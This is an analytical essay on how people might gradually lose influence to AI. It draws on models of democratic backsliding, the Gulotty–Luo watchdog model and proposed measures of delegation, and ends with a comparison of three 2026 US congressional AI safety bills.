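In Rasmussen's model of drift to danger, an organisation can fail by running out of money, overloading its staff, or having an accident. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures tend to move the organisation closer to an accident. People constantly vary how they work and keep the shortcuts that save time. Backup safeguards make the danger harder to see, because ignoring one has no visible effect while the others hold. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a simulation study, reproduced this drift towards the safety limit under pressure for better performance. The simulation shows that the mechanism is coherent, but not how often it causes real accidents.

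Suppose a housing office has 30 people who can decide applications without software, and would need at least 12 of them to keep running if the software failed for a month. The office cuts two of these posts a year, so it has 12 left after nine years and 10 after ten. Nothing happens, because the software hasn't failed. Each budget shows the savings but not the lost safety margin. Meanwhile, the local court may hire fewer people to hear housing appeals because it trusts the office to be careful, and the office may take less care because it trusts the court to catch mistakes.

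Drift to danger does not require anyone to want the outcome, which may make it seem ideal for modeling gradual disempowerment, but its best-developed application to politics still gives ambitious people a role. In *Dodging the autocratic bullet*, Abels, Huttunen and colleagues (2024) applied it to democratic near misses, in which a democracy deteriorates but at least partly recovers within a few years. They treat courts, parliaments, the media and unwritten norms as layers of safety, and note that no institution oversees all the layers at once.

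In Colombia, President Álvaro Uribe won a constitutional change that let him run for a second term, and then sought a third. The Constitutional Court stopped him in 2010, so one layer of protection worked. Abels and colleagues also list cases from Finland, Britain, Spain, Sri Lanka and South Korea, and identify norm-breaking by political elites as a core cause of the danger in every one.

This finding is weaker evidence against leaderless decline than it looks. The researchers found their cases by searching for articles about near misses and democratic backsliding, so they were unlikely to come across a decline that nobody had pushed for. Also, not all the culprits were leaders trying to escape checks on their own power. The culprits in Spain were about 200 civil guards who seized parliament in 1981, and those in Britain were Oswald Mosley's fascists, who never came close to governing.

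Abels and colleagues are more helpful on why people ignore warnings. About 600,000 people live in the most dangerous zone around Vesuvius, and neither experts nor offers of money have persuaded them to leave. The volcano last erupted violently in 1944, and residents seem to give more weight to decades of safety than to a forecast. A council that has used AI for ten years without trouble may similarly dismiss a warning that it couldn't cope without AI.

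The comparison with industrial safety is weakest after something goes wrong. Everyone agrees that a capsized ferry is a disaster, and after one capsized at Zeebrugge, governments required warning lights on the bridge to show whether a ferry's doors were open. People may not agree that a city has failed if it can't run without software, especially if the software works well. Even if they do agree, they may have lost the skills or leverage to change it, whereas the ferry regulators still had both.

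### Giving way before anyone asks

In a market economy, a government can order its officials to build a road but can't normally order a company to build a factory, so it has to offer companies inducements. Lindblom, in *The Market as Prison*, argued that this gives business a special kind of power. If companies stop investing, people lose their jobs and may blame the government, so politicians avoid policies that might deter investors. Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* notes that Lindblom had called this the privileged position of business in 1977. Blokland sees it in how the social democratic government of Brandenburg, in Germany, dealt with Elon Musk over a Tesla factory.

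This power can work without lobbying or a plan. After François Mitterrand became president of France in 1981, his government raised wages and benefits and nationalised banks and large industrial companies. Investors moved money abroad and the trade deficit grew. The government devalued the franc three times in eighteen months and turned to austerity in 1983. The investors didn't have to agree on a strategy, since each could simply protect their own money. (They weren't the whole cause, because France was also trying to expand its economy while its trading partners were in recession.)

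AI puts governments in a similar position. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), governments that regulate too little may expose citizens to risk, while those that regulate too much may drive innovation elsewhere. A state governor who hopes to attract a data centre might drop a rule on AI before any company complains about it.

Countries also compete for the industry by offering it land and resources. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns that governments which buy "sovereign" AI may not control how companies use what those governments provide. In India, the chip designer Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers as part of such efforts. If those developers learn to rely on Nvidia's products, a government would find it harder to switch suppliers later. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) points out that private firms make many of the most important decisions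 about advanced AI, including what to build and when to release it.

Structural power can explain why a government that sees the danger and would like to act still holds back. But governments can resist it. Tucson's council turned down a huge data centre, and the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its best models. Donors to Leading the Future would not have needed to give money if politicians always gave way unprompted.

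Lindblom's argument also describes a power that business has always had in market economies, so it doesn't explain why people would start to lose influence now. Part of that power depends on voters. Governments worry about factories closing because unemployed people vote, which gives companies power but also gives politicians a reason to care about jobs. An AI company with few employees would have less of this power. But if it paid a large share of the country's taxes, the government would still be afraid of losing it, and business would keep its power over the state without having to give people work.

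### Five models compared

Drift to danger best fits the way an office gradually loses the people who could run it without AI. Policy drift better explains why the law may not address this loss, and structural power better explains why a government may be reluctant to change the law. None of the three requires an aggrandizer. But executive aggrandizement has the advantage of focusing on how people lose their means of resistance. Most victims of policy drift can still organise, and the ferry regulators could still write new rules. A good model of gradual disempowerment would need to combine aggrandizement's focus on lost means of resistance with the leaderless pressures in the other models.

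| Model | Does anyone intend the loss? | Is there a visible opponent? | Does anyone break rules? | Does the loss reinforce itself? | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive aggrandizement | Yes | Yes, the leader | Sometimes, though most steps are legal | Yes, because the leader uses each captured institution against the others | Partly, since voters often remove the leader but repairs are slow |
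| Elite collusion | Yes, to protect the elites | Partly, since several groups share the blame | Often, through corruption | Somewhat, until the elites fall out | Yes, if the elites split and voters unite |
| Policy drift | Sometimes, by blocking updates | Rarely | Usually not | Sometimes, but it also provokes new opposition | Yes, if the losers can win a new law |
| Drift to danger | No | No | Often, in small ways | Yes, as shortcuts become normal | Usually before an accident, and only partly afterwards |
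| Structural power of business | Not necessarily | Rarely, since investors act separately | No | Somewhat, as governments come to depend on particular firms | Yes, but often at an economic cost |
| Gradual disempowerment, as hypothesised | Not necessarily | Often not | Rarely | Yes, as people lose skills and leverage | Possibly not |

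## Which defences against backsliding would still work?

Most defences against backsliding target a person. Voters remove a leader, prosecutors charge one, and foreign governments threaten to cut off a leader's aid. If people lose influence to AI without a leader causing it, these defences may have nobody to target. Other defences could still work because they apply to decisions no matter who or what makes them.

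### What each defence needs

Somer and McCoy sort the ways to oppose a backsliding government by whether they go through official institutions and whether they are normal or extraordinary. Among institutional methods, a vote in parliament is normal and impeachment is extraordinary. Among methods outside institutions, sit-ins are normal in most democracies and general strikes are extraordinary. This classification helps an opposition decide how hard to push an incumbent. For AI-driven disempowerment, it is more useful to ask what each defence needs in order to work.

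| Defence | What it needs | Could it work if nobody intends the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a leader | An official whose departure changes the policy | Rarely, since a successor faces the same pressures |
| Prosecution | A crime and someone who committed it | No, if every step is legal |
| Sanctions | Someone who fears the penalty and is able to stop | Only if they apply to all competitors at once |
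| Independent monitoring | Something to measure and the freedom to publish it | Yes |
| Required human decision-makers | A clearly defined decision | Yes, if people have time to decide |
| Scheduled reviews | A date and a body that can refuse | Yes |

A city can require an official to decide every housing application, and it does not have to accuse anyone of wrongdoing to do so. As the earlier example of drift showed, the rule has little effect if the official handles 240 files a day. The city could also limit each official to 20 files a day. It would then need 12 officials for the same work, and they would keep the skills to do it without software. But the limit would cost money every year, so the council would be tempted to raise the limit.

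Scheduled reviews work differently because they change what happens when nobody acts. Suppose the city's software contract ends after three years unless the council votes to renew it. Inaction usually favours whoever benefits from the existing arrangement, but here it ends the delegation. The vote also gives opponents a date to prepare for and a list of councillors to persuade.

But reviews can become routine. The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism Act as a temporary measure in 1974, then kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law replaced it in 2000. A council whose last experienced caseworker has left may also feel it has to renew, so the first review needs to come early.

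### Hidden acts and excused acts

Monitoring can fail because nobody detects a loss, or because people hear the warning but believe the leader did nothing seriously wrong. The political scientists Robert Gulotty and Zhaotian Luo call the first problem backsliding by stealth and the second excusable backsliding. They separate the two in a mathematical model, which Steimer (2026) explains in *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable*.

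The model has a leader, a citizen and a watchdog, such as a newspaper or an anti-corruption agency. The leader sometimes has a chance to undermine democracy. At other times the leader can do something harmless that looks suspicious, or make a small effort to stay above suspicion. Luo's example of a grey-area act is Donald Trump's wish to add himself to Mount Rushmore. The citizen can't see what the leader did and relies on the watchdog, which may be honest, or may be malicious and criticise whatever it finds.

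In the good outcome, citizens remove any leader whom the watchdog criticises. Leaders who aren't attacking democracy then make the small effort needed to avoid the grey area, because doing so keeps them in office. Any suspicious act that the watchdog finds must therefore be a real attack on democracy, so citizens can trust the criticism even from a malicious watchdog.

In this situation, a leader can gain from undermining democracy only by avoiding detection. Suppose staying in office is worth 10 to the leader and extra powers are worth another 5. A leader who behaves well gets 10, while one who undermines democracy gets 15 if undetected and nothing if caught. Undermining democracy is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below one in three.

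In the bad outcome, citizens ignore criticism, so leaders don't bother to avoid the grey area. Many suspicious acts are now harmless, which gives citizens a good reason to keep ignoring criticism. Gulotty and Luo think a country in this position has to re-establish its norms before criticism can work again.

President Richard Nixon relied on secrecy after the Watergate break-in in 1972. When the press and Congress exposed the cover-up, most people believed them. In a July 1973 poll, only 17 per cent of Americans thought the press was just out to get Nixon, and he resigned the next year.

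Thailand's anti-corruption commission found that Thaksin Shinawatra had failed to declare assets properly. His excuse was that he had made an honest mistake, and his lawyers argued that the commission was biased. In 2001, when he was newly elected as prime minister and very popular, the Constitutional Court acquitted him by eight votes to seven.

### How caution can backfire

An honest watchdog that people distrust might try to win their trust by criticising leaders only when it has very strong evidence. Gulotty and Luo find that raising the standard of evidence helps up to a point and then makes things worse.

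Suppose leaders commit 1,000 suspicious acts, of which 100 undermine democracy. A malicious watchdog investigates 100 of the acts, including 10 harmful ones, and condemns all 100. An honest watchdog investigates the other 900, including 90 harmful ones. Citizens can't tell which watchdog a warning comes from.

| Honest watchdog's standard | Its correct warnings | Its false alarms | Share of all warnings that are malicious | Share of all warnings that are correct |
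|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 80 | 160 | 29% | 26% |
| Careful | 60 | 20 | 56% | 39% |
| Very cautious | 10 | 0 | 91% | 18% |

The very cautious watchdog is never wrong, but it warns so rarely that 100 of the 110 warnings people hear are malicious. Gulotty and Luo call this the fake news effect.

The more a voter prefers the leader's policies, the surer she needs to be that a warning of backsliding is correct before she acts on it. Suppose she values the leader's policies at 30 more than the challenger's, and backsliding would leave her 100 worse off. She should remove the leader only if the warning has more than a 30 per cent chance of being correct, and only the careful standard achieves that. If she values the leader's policies at 40 more, the threshold rises to 40 per cent, which no standard in the table meets. Polarisation and distrust of watchdogs therefore make each other's effects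 worse.

The model covers a single act, but real watchdogs can build up a record. Readers who remember that a newspaper was right about the last three scandals have some reason to believe it about the fourth. A record helps less if the leader's supporters never accepted that the newspaper was right.

### Believing a warning about AI

Warnings about AI already face suspicion of self-interest. When Anthropic's chief executive argued for regulation, David Sacks called it regulatory capture. A union that warns about automated decisions also wants to protect its members' jobs. Somer and McCoy describe the same difficulty for opposition parties that want to protect democracy. Voters may dismiss their alarm because the parties also want to win office.

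If universities and statistics offices wait until they are certain that people are losing influence, the public will hear mostly from companies and campaigners in the meantime, and many people may have stopped listening by the time these institutions speak.

Warnings can also divide people who share the same values. In Turkey's 2010 referendum, voters had to accept or reject 26 constitutional amendments together. Somer and McCoy use "cautioners" for voters who judged each amendment separately and decided that the good ones outweighed the bad. Their "alarmists" saw a pattern in the government's behaviour and feared that a few amendments would let it pack the courts, which it later did. A council that assesses each software purchase separately is in much the same position as the cautioners.

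Raising the alarm can also discourage people from taking part in politics. Venezuela's opposition denounced the 2004 recall vote as fraudulent, then struggled to persuade its supporters to vote in local elections later that year. People who hear that humans have already lost control may likewise see no point in attending a council meeting.

Even a warning that everyone believes may not restrain anyone. In Gulotty and Luo's good outcome, leaders behave well because they fear removal and can avoid suspicion without giving up much. But a firm that keeps all its staff to avoid criticism may lose customers to its rivals, and removing its chief executive wouldn't change that.

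A city could decide in advance what a warning will trigger. For example, it could pass a rule that if fewer than 12 officials can decide applications without software, it must train more before it renews its software contract. If an audit office then counted 11, the city would have to train more, even if nobody had done anything wrong.

Publishing on a fixed schedule should also reduce the fake news effect, which depends on the watchdog choosing when to speak. An audit office that publishes the same count every January, whether good or bad, reveals less about its motives. But governments can also interfere with routine statistics. In 2007 Argentina's government removed the official who ran the consumer price index, and for years afterwards official inflation was far below private estimates.

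### What could a monitor measure?

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of human influence, including AI's share of economic output and the share of major decisions made by AI.

Kulveit and colleagues provide a baseline for the economic measure. They note that workers have received around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and that consumer spending is fairly stable at about 70 per cent. A lasting fall in either would be a warning. But if the government replaced lost wages with an income for everyone, consumer spending could hold up even as people came to depend on the state.

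AI's share of output could also understate how much work AI does, because AI is cheap. Suppose a town produces goods and services worth 1,000, of which paperwork accounts for 100. If AI takes over all the paperwork and charges 1 for it, the town's measured output falls to 901 and AI's share is about 0.1 per cent, although AI does work that used to make up a tenth of the economy.

Counting major decisions comes closer to what matters, but a ministry could again dispute whether AI made a decision that a clerk approved. The count would also miss thousands of small decisions about housing or medical treatment.

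One existing partial measure is the Economic Index, which Anthropic has published since February 2025 and which tracks how people use its AI model Claude. In September 2025 the company reported that people handed over a whole task in 39 per cent of conversations, up from 27 per cent about eight months earlier. The index measures delegation directly, but it covers only one company's products and doesn't record whether a task involved any power over other people.

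American federal agencies also publish lists of how they use AI. The 2024 lists contained more than 1,700 uses, over twice as many as the year before. But each tool counts as one use, whether it sorts emails or helps decide who gets a benefit. The lists leave out the military and intelligence agencies, where a loss of human control could matter most.

A more direct test would be to plant errors. Airports already test their staff this way, using software that adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A housing office could slip 20 deliberately wrong recommendations into its files each year. If officials caught 18 in the first year and 5 in the tenth, the city would have good evidence that human approval had become a formality. The test wouldn't show whether tenants had any say over the rules the officials applied, so the city would need other measures for that.

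### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act together in July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues consider the new version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

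The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes the July version of the bill. Large developers would have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier to assess their safety measures. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. A company that pays its own verifier might prefer a very cautious one, so Congress's audit office would also report each year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

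Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Targeted News Service carried his announcement on 3 December. In September, he had praised the idea of truly independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the bill would also impose civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger rules. It has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy.

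| Provision | Responsible party or checkpoint | Would it limit slow displacement? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and yearly audits (FRONTIER, July version) | A named developer and a yearly checkpoint | No |
| Approval before release (MONITOR) | A checkpoint for each advanced model | No |
| Tests by government evaluators (SAFE) | A checkpoint before release or internal use | No |
| Liability for unintended actions (SAFE) | A developer whom victims can sue | Hardly, since most displacement comes from intended uses |
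| Human oversight and limits on growing capabilities (SAFE) | A checkpoint inside AI companies | Partly |

Like Australia's planned rules, these provisions mostly address AI that misbehaves, so they would do little about a city that slowly hands its housing decisions to software that works as intended.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The same software could cause $2 million of damage in each of a thousand cities without any one incident coming near that threshold. The Act also places its duties on companies that train very large models, not on the city that decides how many caseworkers to keep.

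The SAFE AI Act comes closest to limiting displacement. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow the office to ban fully automated AI research. That would keep people involved in one important kind of work, and slower progress would give other institutions more time to adapt. But most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months, and none of the provisions described would require a hospital or ministry to keep people who could work without AI.

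An earlier Senate bill, from 2025, covered a wider range of harms. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a testing programme in the Department of Energy, with penalties of at least $1 million a day for developers who didn't take part. The programme would also have examined AI's threats to labour markets and civil liberties. It could have measured displacement but wouldn't have limited it.

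### Could these powers help an aggrandizer?

A president who can block dangerous models might also block the models of companies that oppose him. The Center for American Progress has raised this fear about the informal licensing that began in June 2026, and a law could make the power permanent.

The July FRONTIER Act tries to limit the danger. A provisional order to suspend a model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The government could renew a final order only with fresh findings. A company could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order.

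These limits could still leave room for abuse. A provisional order issued on 1 October 2028 could last until 15 November, eight days after the presidential election. A court might lift it sooner, but an aggrandizer may already have weakened the courts. The bill would also stop officials from using other powers against a model on the grounds of an imminent catastrophic risk, but they could give a different reason.

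Compulsory approval may be easier to abuse than emergency orders. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company could release its model unless the government issued and defended an order. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would need permission first, so officials who wanted to hurt it might only have to delay, unless the law set a deadline. The SAFE AI Act carries a different risk, because government evaluators inside the companies could learn about new models before other outsiders.

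Leaving the law as it is wouldn't remove the danger, since the Commerce Department used existing export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its models. A law that required published orders and time limits could restrain an administration more than the present secret framework does. State laws could help too, because a president who captured the federal regulator would still have to deal with the states. The July FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on several of the subjects it covered, but Hashim and colleagues report that none of the current bills would override stronger state laws.

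Yearly counts of skilled staff and limits on caseloads carry less of this risk. A president might falsify the count, but couldn't use it to decide who gets the best AI.
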